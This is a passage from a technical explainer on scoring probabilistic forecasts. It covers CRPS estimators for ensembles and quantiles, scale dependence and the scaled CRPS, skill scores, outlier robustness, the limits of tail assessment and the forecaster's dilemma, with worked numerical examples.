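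The CRPS is also lower (better) when a forecast puts probability close to the outcome, even if not exactly on it. The two earlier forecasts had the same log score of 0.69 for a return of −4%, but the one that spread its probability between −5% and −3% has a CRPS of 0.17. The one that put 90% of its probability around a gain of 10% has a CRPS of 11.3.

### Point forecasts on the same leaderboard

A point forecast $\hat y$ is a distribution with all its probability on one number. Its cumulative distribution jumps from 0 to 1 at $\hat y$, so the squared gap in the CRPS is 1 between $\hat y$ and $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The CRPS is the integral of this squared gap, so it equals the absolute error $|y-\hat y|$.

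A benchmark can therefore rank models that forecast distributions alongside models that forecast single numbers. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for public data streams such as river flow, air pollution and the price of Bitcoin. Models forecast values that don't exist yet, and the benchmark scores the forecasts when the data arrive. If a method gives only a point forecast, the evaluator treats that forecast as a "degenerate predictive distribution", meaning one with no spread.

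This convention treats the point model as certain. In the simplified market, a point model that forecasts zero every day has an average CRPS of 1.596, much worse than Model B's 1.208, although zero is also Model B's median. When outcomes are normal, the average CRPS of a perfect point forecast is $\sqrt2$ times that of a perfect distribution. To match the perfect distribution, a point model would need an MAE 29% lower than that of the distribution's median. A normal forecast with the right mean still beats a point forecast on average even if its standard deviation is 2.8 times the true value.

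On individual days, a point forecast can still score better than the full distribution. For the calm return of 0.5%, Model B's median alone would have scored 0.50, better than the 0.57 for its full distribution. Even a correct normal forecast scores worse than its own median on about 21% of days, when the outcome lands very close to the centre.

The penalty is fair if the leaderboard is for people who need to know the risk of a large loss, because a point forecast doesn't help them. But the score is a bad guide to which model has the better central forecasts, and it makes more sense to compare those using the MAE of every model's median.

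Another option is to give the point model a distribution before scoring it. The appendix of *LiveHouse-TS* describes this treatment instead of the degenerate one. The software either calls the model repeatedly, if its outputs vary, or adds resampled past errors to its forecast. With a long history, resampled errors would turn the constant forecast of zero into the long-run mixture of calm and turbulent returns, which has an average CRPS of 1.195, and the point model would then beat Model B. The choice of convention changes the point model's score by 0.40, five times the gap between Models A and B, so leaderboard maintainers need to state which convention they use.

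### Estimating the CRPS from an ensemble

For an ensemble with members $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the standard estimator replaces both expectations in the distance form with averages:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M|x_i-y|-\frac1{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^M\sum_{j=1}^M|x_i-x_j| .$$

This is the exact CRPS of a distribution that gives each member a probability of $1/M$. As an estimate for the distribution that produced the members, it is too high on average. The double sum includes $M$ pairs in which a member is compared with itself, and their distance is always zero, so the estimator subtracts too little. The average excess is

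$$\frac1{2M}E|X-X'| ,$$

which for a correct normal forecast is a fraction $1/M$ of the true score. Suppose an evaluator scores Model A from random draws and Model B from the normal formula. With ten draws, Model A's expected score rises from 1.128 to 1.241, and it loses to Model B. It needs at least 15 draws to win.

The bias also rewards overconfidence. If forecasters have to submit ten random draws from a normal distribution, they get the best expected score by using a standard deviation 17% below the true one. With 50 draws, the best standard deviation is still 4% below the true one.

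The *fair* CRPS removes the bias by dividing the double sum by $2M(M-1)$ instead of $2M^2$. If the members are independent draws from the underlying distribution, its expected value equals that distribution's CRPS. Smaller ensembles give noisier scores, but the equality is exact for any ensemble of two or more members, contrary to Zamo and Naveau's remark that it holds only for more than about 20.

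Comparing every pair takes a long time for large ensembles, since 10,000 members make 100 million terms. Sorting the members from $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(M)}$ avoids this. The standard estimator becomes

$$\frac2M\sum_{i=1}^M\left(\mathbf 1\{y\le x_{(i)}\}-\frac{i-\tfrac12}{M}\right)\big(x_{(i)}-y\big),$$

and the fair version replaces $(i-\tfrac12)/M$ with $(i-1)/(M-1)$. Take members at −1, 0 and 2 and an outcome of 0.5. The standard score is

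$$\tfrac23\big(\tfrac16\cdot1.5+\tfrac12\cdot0.5+\tfrac16\cdot1.5\big)=0.5 ,$$

and the fair score is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\cdot0.5\approx0.17$.

Each term is a pinball loss, so the standard estimator treats the sorted members as quantiles at the levels $0.5/M$, $1.5/M$ and so on. The fair version treats the lowest member as the 0% quantile and the highest as the 100% quantile. As long as the outcome falls between them, these two members add nothing to the score, however extreme they are. With only two members, the fair score is zero whenever the outcome is between them. The fair score is therefore useful only as an average over many forecasts.

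Zamo and Naveau tested both estimators on standard normal forecasts, for which they knew the true CRPS. They first fixed one outcome and drew 1,000 ensembles of each size. Errors of 10% still occurred with several hundred members. Going from 100 to 300 members reduced the typical error of the fair version from about 7% to 4%, which matches the usual square-root rule for random samples, although they call it poor scaling. Averages over many forecasts were much more reliable. With ten members, the average from the standard estimator settled after about 300 forecasts, but at too high a value. The fair version came close to the true average even with small ensembles.

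The difference also shows up in real forecasts. Zamo and Naveau scored wind speed forecasts from a 21-member Canadian ensemble, made 42 hours ahead for a location in France. For 2011, the average CRPS was about 0.75 metres per second with the standard estimator and 0.70 with the fair one. A 7% gap could easily change which of two weather models scores better.

They recommend the fair version for estimating how well an infinitely large ensemble would do, and the standard version for judging the ensemble that users receive. The scoringrules library uses the standard version by default, because people usually have to make decisions from the members they have. According to its documentation, this implies a zero probability of outcomes outside the members' range. The weather library earthkit-meteo offers both versions and also defaults to the standard one. Two studies can therefore report different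 CRPS values for the same forecasts.

### Estimating the CRPS from quantiles

Many machine-learning models issue a list of quantiles instead of random draws. The fair correction is meant for random samples, so it is wrong for quantiles, and Zamo and Naveau found that it made the scores too low. The standard estimator was very accurate, even with fewer than ten quantiles, if the $M$ quantiles were at levels $0.5/M$, $1.5/M$ and so on. These are the levels its sorted formula assumes.

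Some methods return the same value for many of the requested quantiles. In the French wind data, one method produced on average only about 100 different values for 1,002 requested quantiles. In simulations with only 30 quantile levels at random positions, the scores were clearly biased, though interpolating between the distinct values helped. With fewer than about 30 distinct values, Zamo and Naveau advise against using the score of any single forecast and recommend caution even with average scores.

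GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, needs only nine quantiles. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, set out its calculation. If $q_{t,k}$ is the forecast quantile for time $t$ at level $\alpha_k$, the score is

$$\frac19\sum_{k=1}^{9}\frac{2\sum_t\rho_{\alpha_k}(q_{t,k},y_t)}{\sum_t|y_t|},\qquad \alpha_k=0.1,\,0.2,\dots,0.9 .$$

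Dividing by the total size of the outcomes removes the units, so the result can no longer be read as an absolute error. The benchmark also divides each model's score by the score of a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios over 97 test cases.

The table applies the nine-quantile formula to the simplified market, using long-run averages.

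| Forecast | Exact CRPS | Average over nine levels | After division by mean absolute outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.128 | 1.235 | 0.774 |
| Model B | 1.208 | 1.316 | 0.825 |
| The single number zero | 1.596 | 1.596 | 1.000 |

The approximation hardly changes the gap between Models A and B, but it is 9% too high for both because it leaves out the extreme levels, where pinball losses are smaller. It is exact for a point forecast, so it gives point models an unfair advantage over models that issue distributions. If the nine levels were instead placed at 5.6%, 16.7% and so on up to 94.4%, the average for a correct normal forecast would be less than 1% too high.

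Nine evenly spaced quantile levels cannot test a forecast beyond the outermost quantiles. On a turbulent day, Model A's 10% and 90% quantiles are −3.84% and 3.84%. Suppose a second model agrees with Model A for returns between −4% and 4% but gives larger moves zero probability, and puts the leftover probability exactly at −4% and 4%. All nine quantiles are the same, so the two models get the same score on every outcome. But losses of more than 4% occur on 9% of turbulent days, and the true 1% value at risk is 6.98%. The nine-quantile score is proper but not strictly proper. The exact CRPS would distinguish the two models, but it reacts weakly to the tails, so the second model's expected score would be only 0.013 higher than Model A's 1.69.

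This limits what benchmark results can show about the value of detailed forecasts. Wen, Gifford and colleagues trained versions of their model to predict 9, 21 or 99 quantiles, with the two larger sets extending to the 1% and 99% levels. For a fair comparison, they scored all three versions only on the levels from 10% to 90%, and the scores were 0.482, 0.481 and 0.480. They conclude that a coarse set of quantiles is enough to capture the general shape of the distribution. The experiment supports that for the middle 80%, but it didn't test the accuracy of the extra quantiles in the tails.

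## How each score weighs calm and volatile periods

Suppose a model's standard deviation is 10% too high every day. In the simplified market, its excess log score is 0.0085 nats on both calm and turbulent days. Its excess CRPS is 0.0013 on a calm day and 0.0040 on a turbulent day, because the true standard deviation is three times as large on turbulent days. An average CRPS therefore depends mostly on how well a model does in turbulent periods, while an average log score weights calm and turbulent periods equally.

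### Local scale invariance

The excess scores for normal forecasts show where the difference comes from. If the true standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the forecast states $k\sigma$, with the correct mean, they become

$$\text{LogS:}\quad \log k+\frac{1}{2k^2}-\frac12,\qquad\qquad \text{CRPS:}\quad \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\Big[\sqrt{2(1+k^2)}-1-k\Big].$$

The first expression depends only on the ratio $k$, while the second is also proportional to $\sigma$. If $k=1+t$ for a small relative error $t$, the excess log score is about $t^2$ and the excess CRPS is about $0.14\,\sigma t^2$.

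Bolin and Wallin (2019) generalize this in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*. They take a true distribution with scale $\sigma$ and a forecast that is slightly off in its centre, its width or both, by amounts proportional to $\sigma$. A score is *locally scale invariant* if the excess score for such an error doesn't depend on $\sigma$. Under smoothness conditions on the distribution, they prove that the log score has this property and that the excess CRPS grows in proportion to $\sigma$. For squared error, the excess grows in proportion to $\sigma^2$, so a mean forecast that is off by a tenth of a standard deviation adds nine times as much expected squared error on a turbulent day with three times the $\sigma$ of a calm one.

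The same relative error produces the same gaps in probability on calm and turbulent days, but on turbulent days the CRPS adds up the squared gaps over a range of thresholds three times as wide. The difference between two forecasts' log scores depends only on the ratio of their densities at the outcome, and $\sigma$ cancels from that ratio.

Bolin and Wallin don't require the score itself to be the same at every scale. Such a score would ignore sharpness and so rank predictive distributions poorly.

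### Two models that the scores rank differently

The weighting can decide which of two wrong models ranks higher. Model C is exact on calm days but forecasts a standard deviation of 4.2 on turbulent days, when the true value is 3. Model D is exact on turbulent days but forecasts 1.5 on calm days, when the true value is 1. Both forecast a mean of zero every day, so they tie on MAE and RMSE.

Model C's error is a ratio of $k=1.4$, which gives

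$$\log 1.4+\frac{1}{2(1.4)^2}-\frac12=0.092,\qquad \frac{3}{\sqrt\pi}\big[\sqrt{5.92}-2.4\big]=0.056 .$$

Model D's ratio is 1.5, and its errors occur when $\sigma=1$:

$$\log 1.5+\frac{1}{2(1.5)^2}-\frac12=0.128,\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\big[\sqrt{6.5}-2.5\big]=0.028 .$$

Each model is wrong on half of the days, so the averages are half of these values.

| Average excess | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
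| Log score | **0.046** | 0.064 |
| CRPS | 0.028 | **0.014** |

The two scores rank the models differently, and more data would not change that. Model C has the better log score because its relative error is smaller (40% against 50%), while Model D has the better CRPS because its error in percentage points is smaller (0.5 against 1.2).

The two scores can disagree without finely tuned numbers. If Model D stays the same, they disagree whenever Model C's standard deviation for turbulent days is between about 3.8 and 4.5. With the original models, they disagree when turbulent days make up between 33% and 58% of the test period. Model C has the lower average on both scores when the share of turbulent days is below that range, and Model D does when it is above.

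Which ranking is more useful depends on what the forecasts are for. Suppose a fund always holds a $1 million position and sets aside reserves equal to its 1% value at risk. Model C makes it reserve $27,900 too much on turbulent days, and Model D makes it reserve $11,600 too much on calm days, so Model C's error is more expensive. Another fund adjusts its position every day to keep its value at risk at $50,000. It has more reason to care about relative errors, because Model C makes its position 29% too small on turbulent days and Model D makes it 33% too small on calm days.

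### How a few observations can dominate the CRPS

Bolin and Wallin also show that scale dependence can make it harder to find a correct model. They simulated 500 series of 600 returns each, in which the logarithm of volatility, $X_t$, drifts up and down:

$$X_t=0.95\,X_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad y_t=\sigma_Y\,e^{X_t}\,\eta_t .$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, $\eta_t$ is standard normal, and $\sigma_Y$ is 1. The forecaster observes $X_t$ before forecasting $y_t$. For each series, Bolin and Wallin compared the correct model with one that set $\sigma_Y$ too high and another that set it too low by the same amount. The correct model had the best average log score considerably more often than it had the best average CRPS.

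Unlike Models C and D, the wrong models here have the same relative error every day, so the expected CRPS also ranks the correct model first. But the average CRPS over a finite series is noisy. With these parameters, the standard deviation of returns lies between 0.04 and 23 on 95% of days, and the most volatile 5% of days account for nearly half of the expected CRPS. A series of 600 days contains only about 30 such days, and they tend to cluster. The noise would be much smaller in the simplified market, where volatility only triples.

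Bolin and Wallin found the same concentration in real data. They fitted a regression model to daily pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Removing about 20 of the segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS, so 9% of the sample contributed more than half of the total score. Comparing two models by CRPS would largely measure how well they predict the busiest streets.

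Spatial data have a similar problem even when every location has the same variance. If an evaluator predicts each observation from all the others, the forecasts for isolated locations are the most uncertain, so those locations influence the average CRPS most. Locations with many nearby measurements, where a good model should be able to predict precisely, influence it least.

### The scaled CRPS

An evaluator who wants equal weights could use the log score, but that requires a density. Bolin and Wallin's alternative, the *scaled CRPS* (SCRPS), uses the same two expectations as the CRPS, so it is just as easy to compute from an ensemble. With lower values better, it is

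$$\text{SCRPS}(F,y)=\frac{E|X-y|}{E|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\log E|X-X'| ,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are again independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the distance to the outcome relative to the forecast's own spread. On its own it would reward vague forecasts, because a larger spread makes any error look small. The second term charges for that spread.

To see why the score is proper, let $S(F,G)$ be the expected CRPS and $H(F)=S(F,F)$ its entropy. Up to constants, twice the SCRPS is the CRPS divided by $H(F)$, plus $\log H(F)$. Its expected value satisfies

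$$\frac{S(F,G)}{H(F)}+\log H(F)\;\ge\;\frac{H(G)}{H(F)}+\log H(F)\;\ge\;1+\log H(G).$$

The first inequality holds because the CRPS is proper. The second holds because $a/x+\log x$ is lowest at $x=a$. QLIKE works for the same reason, with the squared return in place of the CRPS. Replacing the absolute distances in the SCRPS with squared distances gives the Dawid–Sebastiani score, up to constants.

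For a normal forecast with ratio $k$, the excess SCRPS is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(1+1/k^2\big)}-1+\tfrac12\log k ,$$

which doesn't contain $\sigma$. The average excess is 0.019 for Model C and 0.026 for Model D, the same order as under the log score. In the volatility simulation, the SCRPS and the log score picked the correct model almost equally often. The poor result of the CRPS there was thus due to its weighting and not to its lack of a density.

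The SCRPS can't score a point forecast or an ensemble whose members are all equal, because the spread in the denominator would be zero. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to the spread inside the logarithm and adjusting the first term to match, but the score then depends on the constant. The SCRPS is also harder to explain than the CRPS. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, object that it lacks a straightforward interpretation and isn't a measure of relative error.

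### When large-scale errors should count for more

Equal weights are not always fairer. In Bolin and Wallin's example of disease counts, weighting every county equally would give each person in a small county more influence than each person in a large one. A health service that has to provide beds for all patients would rather avoid an error of 500 patients in a city than an error of five in a village, even if the village error is proportionally larger.

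The result depends on the kind of error, though. If counts follow a Poisson distribution and a model misstates the rate per person by the same percentage everywhere, its excess log score in each county is proportional to population. Large counties still count for more, because the same percentage error is more standard deviations there. Counties get equal weight only when their errors are equal in standard deviations.

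Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) argue for giving dry and wet areas equal weight when scoring forecasts of extreme rainfall, in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*. Drains and bridges in dry areas are built for less rain, so a moderate storm there can do as much harm as a huge storm in a wet area, and accuracy matters equally in both. The same argument applies to an investor who holds larger positions in calm markets, but not to one whose position never changes.

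### Dividing by a reference score

Many evaluators deal with differences in scale by reporting skill scores. In weather forecasting, the usual one is the *CRPS skill score*, which compares averages over the whole test period, as in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026):

$$1-\frac{\text{average CRPS of the model}}{\text{average CRPS of the reference}} .$$

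According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026), percentage improvements are attractive because readers can interpret them. For example, a 10% improvement may justify the effort of switching to a new method, while a 1% improvement may not.

Skill scores require expected scores to be positive, which rules out the log score in general. Model A's skill relative to Model B would be 11.5% with returns in percentages, but −10.7% with returns as decimals, where both average log scores are negative.

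Dividing every model's overall average by the same number doesn't change the weights of calm and turbulent days. With Model B as the reference, the CRPS skill is 4.3% for Model C and 5.5% for Model D, so Model D is still ahead. The order can change if the evaluator calculates a separate ratio for each kind of day and then averages the ratios:

| CRPS relative to Model B | Calm days | Turbulent days | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
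|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.814 | 1.014 | 0.914 | 0.909 |
| Model D | 0.855 | 0.982 | 0.918 | 0.916 |

Now Model C is ahead, although it does worse than Model B on turbulent days. With the arithmetic mean, the ranking depends on the reference. If the reference were $N(0,100)$ every day, Model D would win, with 0.439 against 0.444. With the geometric mean, the ranking is the same for any reference, because changing the reference multiplies every model's result by the same factor.

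For that reason, the benchmark *fev-bench* (2025) averages each model's errors within a task, divides that average by a baseline's, and takes the geometric mean of these ratios over tasks. It limits the ratios to between 0.01 and 100 so that no single task dominates. According to *PathFM* (2026), the newer benchmark TIME also averages ratios this way. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026), a live benchmark of European electricity prices, demand, and wind and solar generation, likewise pools errors over each series before dividing by a baseline.

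These methods stop series with large values from dominating those with small ones. But a turbulent month within a series still has more influence than a calm month, because the scores are divided only after they are averaged over time. Averaging daily skill scores instead would make the score improper.

### Normalising by the outcomes

Another common method divides the CRPS by the average absolute value of the outcomes over the forecast period. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting with the help of documents, does this for every task. *Context is Key* (2024), a benchmark that combines time series with text, avoids the method because it makes the CRPS improper and produces very large scores for series close to zero.

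For example, suppose demand tomorrow will be either 10 or 40 units, with equal probability, and the evaluator divides the CRPS by the outcome. An error then counts four times as much if demand is 10, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by giving a demand of 10 a probability of 80% instead of the true 50%. A longer forecast period reduces this distortion only if high and low outcomes average out within it.

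*Context is Key* instead sets the scale to the average gap between the highest and lowest values in 25 other instances of the same task. If those instances were independent of the ones being scored, the score would remain proper. Their time windows may overlap, so independence isn't guaranteed, but the remaining distortion is much smaller.

For volatility models, the evaluator can divide each day's CRPS by a volatility estimate made before the outcome is known. All models must get the same divisor, and it must not depend on their forecasts. The score then remains strictly proper because, as Pic and colleagues explain, a sum of strictly proper scores with fixed positive weights is strictly proper. If the evaluator divides by the true standard deviations of 1 and 3, Model C is ahead, with an average excess of 0.009 compared with 0.014 for Model D. In practice, the divisor would come from a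 model such as GARCH, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing any results.

### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

When outcomes are positive, an evaluator can take logarithms of both the forecasts and the outcomes before computing the CRPS. Bosse and colleagues recommend this for epidemics, alongside the usual score. If there are 1,000 cases, forecasts of 500 and 2,000 have absolute errors of 500 and 1,000, but on the log scale both errors are $\log 2=0.69$. If cases grow exponentially at an average rate $r$ over $t$ days, the log-scale error of a point forecast equals $t$ times its error in $r$. The log scale therefore penalises overestimates and underestimates of the growth rate equally when they are the same size, whereas the original scale penalises overestimates more.

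Taking logarithms also evens out the weights when the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, because a correct forecast then has an expected CRPS of about $(\sigma/\mu)/\sqrt\pi$ on the log scale, whatever the size of the outcome. For Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean, taking the square root does this instead.

Bosse and colleagues tested the idea on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from seven models in 32 European locations, made between March 2021 and December 2022. They scored the forecasts with a quantile approximation of the CRPS. On the original scale, the scores of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecast rose almost in proportion to its median, as the median raised to an estimated power between 0.83 and 0.89. On the log scale, the scores hardly depended on the median.

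For any single outcome, the models ranked mostly the same on both scales, but their ranking by average score changed noticeably. Forecasts of further growth after a peak had passed scored very badly on the original scale. On the log scale, that error mattered less, and failing to predict a new wave while cases were still low mattered more. One model that often overshot ranked higher on the log scale. The Hub's baseline model ranked lower for cases, because it often gave substantial probability to values near zero, which made its forecasts extremely wide on that scale. The combined forecast ranked first on both scales.

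Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* uses the same offset. The size of the offset affects the weights. With an offset of 0.001, the smallest locations had the most influence on the European results, while a very large offset gave nearly the same weights as the original scale.

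Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself, rather than of the forecasts and observations before scoring, makes the score improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the true standard deviation on the log scale was 1, forecasters got the best expected score by stating 0.9.

This method doesn't suit daily returns because they can be negative. Dividing them by a volatility estimate is the closer equivalent. An evaluator who cares about both absolute and relative errors can also combine scores from the two scales in a weighted sum, as Bosse and colleagues suggest, which makes the trade-off explicit.

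## Outliers, tails and the shape of the distribution

Two forecasts can have the same mean and standard deviation but disagree about how often very large moves happen. An example is a standard normal distribution and a Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled so that its variance is also 1. (Fewer degrees of freedom mean fatter tails.) The *t* has a higher density near zero and beyond about ±2.5, and a lower density in between. The table shows the penalties for six outcomes.

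| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, normal | 0.92 | 1.42 | 2.92 | 5.42 | 13.42 | 50.92 |
| Log score, Student's *t* | 0.71 | 1.58 | 3.26 | 4.87 | 7.41 | 11.32 |
| CRPS, normal | 0.23 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 2.44 | 4.44 | 9.44 |
| CRPS, Student's *t* | 0.20 | 0.62 | 1.50 | 2.47 | 4.47 | 9.46 |

At an outcome of 5, the log scores differ by 6.0 nats, because the *t* has about 400 times the density there. The CRPS values differ by only 0.03, and the normal forecast has the slightly better one. When the outcome is far from the forecast, nearly all draws from the forecast lie on the same side of it, so the CRPS is approximately

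$$|y-\mu|-\tfrac12E|X-X'| .$$

Beyond that point, the shape of the forecast affects the CRPS only through the average distance between two draws from it. Half that distance is 0.564 for the normal and 0.536 for the *t*, which is more concentrated in the centre. The CRPS gap therefore levels off at about 0.03, while the gap in log scores keeps growing.

If the true distribution is the *t*, forecasting the normal instead raises the expected CRPS by 0.0025, or about 0.5%. Nearly all of that increase comes from thresholds between −2 and 2. The expected log score rises by 0.047 nats, and more than half of that increase comes from outcomes beyond ±4, which occur on about one day in 280.

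### When one day decides the comparison

Suppose the outcome of 5 is genuine. The normal forecast implies a move at least that large, up or down, about once in 7,000 years of trading, while the *t* implies one every three years. Someone choosing a risk model should give that day a lot of weight, and the log score does: the *t*'s advantage over the normal on that day is as large as its total advantage over 128 average days.

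Now suppose the 5 is a recording error and returns really are normal. The normal forecast then scores better than the *t* by an average of 0.025 nats a day, so the error cancels about 240 days of that advantage, almost a trading year.

Errors in price data can be far larger. If a data provider forgets to adjust for a two-for-one stock split, the share price appears to halve. In the simplified market, a recorded return of −50% on a calm day would add 1,251 nats to Model A's loss and 252 to Model B's. Model A would take nearly 16 years of average days to make up the difference, compared with nine days under the CRPS.

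An evaluator can't determine from the score alone which case applies, and has to check the largest outcomes against another source, preferably under a rule written before anyone sees the scores. Only values that are wrong should be corrected or removed. Removing a return just because it is surprisingly large would favour models with thin tails. It also helps to report how much of the gap between two models comes from a handful of days. If one day decides the ranking, the evaluator should identify it.

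### How fast the penalties grow

Gneiting and Raftery noted that the CRPS is less sensitive to outliers than the log score, but this depends on the forecast. Under a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the outcome and the CRPS grows linearly. Bolin and Wallin point out that the difference disappears under a Laplace forecast. With its centre at zero and scale $b$, the scores are

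$$\text{LogS}=\log(2b)+\frac{|y|}{b},\qquad \text{CRPS}=|y|+b\,e^{-|y|/b}-\tfrac34 b ,$$

so both grow linearly. Under the Student's *t* forecast, the log score grows even more slowly than the CRPS. Doubling a large outcome adds only about 4.2 nats, while the CRPS roughly doubles.

Bolin and Wallin call a score *robust* if, for every forecast, the penalty stays below some limit however extreme the outcome is. The log score, the CRPS and the scaled CRPS are not robust. Bolin and Wallin illustrate the problem with two models and two observations. The narrow model forecasts $N(0,\,0.01^2)$ for the first observation and $N(5,\,0.8^2)$ for the second. The wide model forecasts $N(0,\,0.1^2)$ and $N(4.9,\,0.85^2)$. The outcomes are 0 and 0.5, so the first equals the mean of both forecasts, and the second is more than five standard deviations from the mean of either forecast.

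| Average score | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 6.42 | **6.38** |
| CRPS | 2.02 | **1.97** |
| Scaled CRPS | **1.70** | 2.09 |

The narrow model gains 2.3 nats on the first observation and loses 2.4 on the second. Bolin and Wallin consider the log score and CRPS rankings unintuitive, because the narrow model is clearly more accurate for the first observation and both models are about equally bad for the second. Two observations can't establish which model is better, and if the second outcome really was 0.5, that would be a good reason to distrust both. But if someone misplaced a decimal point and the outcome was actually 5.0, the narrow model would do better on all three scores.

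Their *robust CRPS* caps every distance at a constant $c$:

$$E\big[\min(|X-y|,\,c)\big]-\tfrac12E\big[\min(|X-X'|,\,c)\big].$$

This score is proper and never exceeds $c$. With $c=3$, a standard normal forecast scores 2.44 for an outcome of 5 or 50. But the choice of $c$ can decide the ranking. In the example with two observations, the narrow model scores better with $c=1$ (0.334 against 0.340), and the wide model scores better with $c=3$ (1.264 against 1.271).

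Capping also doesn't help much when two forecasts have the same centre, because their CRPS gap already levels off. In the stock split example, a cap of 9 percentage points would leave the gap between Models A and B at 0.70. A fixed cap also doesn't suit changing volatility. Nine points is three standard deviations on a turbulent day but nine standard deviations on a calm day, so the cap would leave most errors in calm periods unchanged. An ideal cap would follow the true volatility, which nobody knows. Bolin and Wallin suggest setting the cap from a reference forecast, but they still regard this as problematic. To their knowledge, it is an open question how to build a proper score that protects against outliers at every scale.

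### What expected scores cannot show about tails

A forecast can have a good average score and still have the wrong tail, even with clean data and an unlimited number of observations. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this for all proper scoring rules with finite expected scores.

Let $G$ be the true distribution and $F$ one with a heavier tail. A forecaster issues the mixture $F_\lambda=(1-\lambda)G+\lambda F$, where $\lambda$ is small. If outcomes came from the mixture itself, then forecasting the mixture would have an expected penalty no higher than forecasting $G$, because the score is proper. Writing this out gives

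$$(1-\lambda)S(F_\lambda,G)+\lambda S(F_\lambda,F)\;\le\;(1-\lambda)S(G,G)+\lambda S(G,F).$$

Propriety also means that $S(F_\lambda,F)$ is at least $S(F,F)$. Therefore

$$S(F_\lambda,G)-S(G,G)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big[S(G,F)-S(F,F)\big],$$

and the right side shrinks to zero with $\lambda$. But far enough out, the heavier component determines how quickly the mixture's tail probabilities fall, no matter how small its share is. A forecast can thus have the wrong kind of tail and an expected score as close to the best possible one as we like.

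For example, suppose the truth is a standard normal and the forecast is a mixture of 99.9% that normal and 0.1% Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom. The expected log score rises by no more than about 0.001 nats, and the expected CRPS by less than one ten-millionth. Yet the forecast probability of a value below −10 is about one in a million, while the true probability is less than one in $10^{23}$.

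*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the theorem and concludes that proper scores offer no advantage for deciding whether a forecast has the right tail behaviour. Landsgesell and colleagues likewise warn that models for tabular data can have similar average scores but different tails.

The theorem concerns the tail's limiting behaviour, such as the rate at which probabilities decay or the largest possible outcome. Brehmer and Strokorb note that these features are often used only to estimate something less extreme, such as a high quantile. Conditional value at risk is not elicitable alone, but it is elicitable together with value at risk, so a risk manager can score forecasts of both, even though no score can be used to verify the whole tail. Comparing these forecasts may still require many observations.

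### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasts after something has gone wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether its demand forecast was any good. Even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low on such days, because the shop only asks when demand has been unusually high.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Sebastian Lerch and colleagues show how badly this can distort a comparison. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a distribution with a different mean, and compared three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knows each mean and issues the true distribution. The unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, a standard normal. The extremist also knows each mean but issues the true distribution shifted up by 2.5 long-run standard deviations.

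| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.46** | 0.96 | **1.22** | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | **0.79** | 5.90 | **1.88** |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall and the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. This can happen even with a proper score, because the score becomes improper when cases are selected by their outcome. If the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best by issuing a density proportional to $w(y)g(y)$ instead of the true density $g(y)$. If an evaluator in the simplified market looked only at losses of more than 3%, forecasters would do best to put all their probability on such losses, although the true chance of one is 15.9% even on a turbulent day.

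The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the mean explain most of the variation, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases.

They also found the reversal in forecasts of US GDP growth from 1985 to 2011. For the current quarter, a model with changing coefficients and volatility had a better CRPS than a model with constant ones, 0.292 against 0.330. On the roughly 10% of quarters with growth below 0.1%, the constant model had a slightly better CRPS and a much better log score, 1.63 against 2.02. For inflation, selecting only the highest outcomes made all four models in the study appear to forecast better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

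Selecting cases by what forecasters knew beforehand doesn't cause this problem. For instance, an evaluator can compare models on days when a GARCH model forecast high volatility, as long as the comparison includes those that turned out calm.

### Scores that focus on a tail

To emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration, evaluators can put the weight inside the score and keep every case. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* of Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) weights the Brier scores at different thresholds:

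$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(x)\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx .$$

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) proposed the *censored likelihood score*, which does the same job for the log score:

$$\text{CSL}(F,y)=-w(y)\log f(y)-\big(1-w(y)\big)\log\!\Big(1-\int w(x)f(x)\,dx\Big).$$

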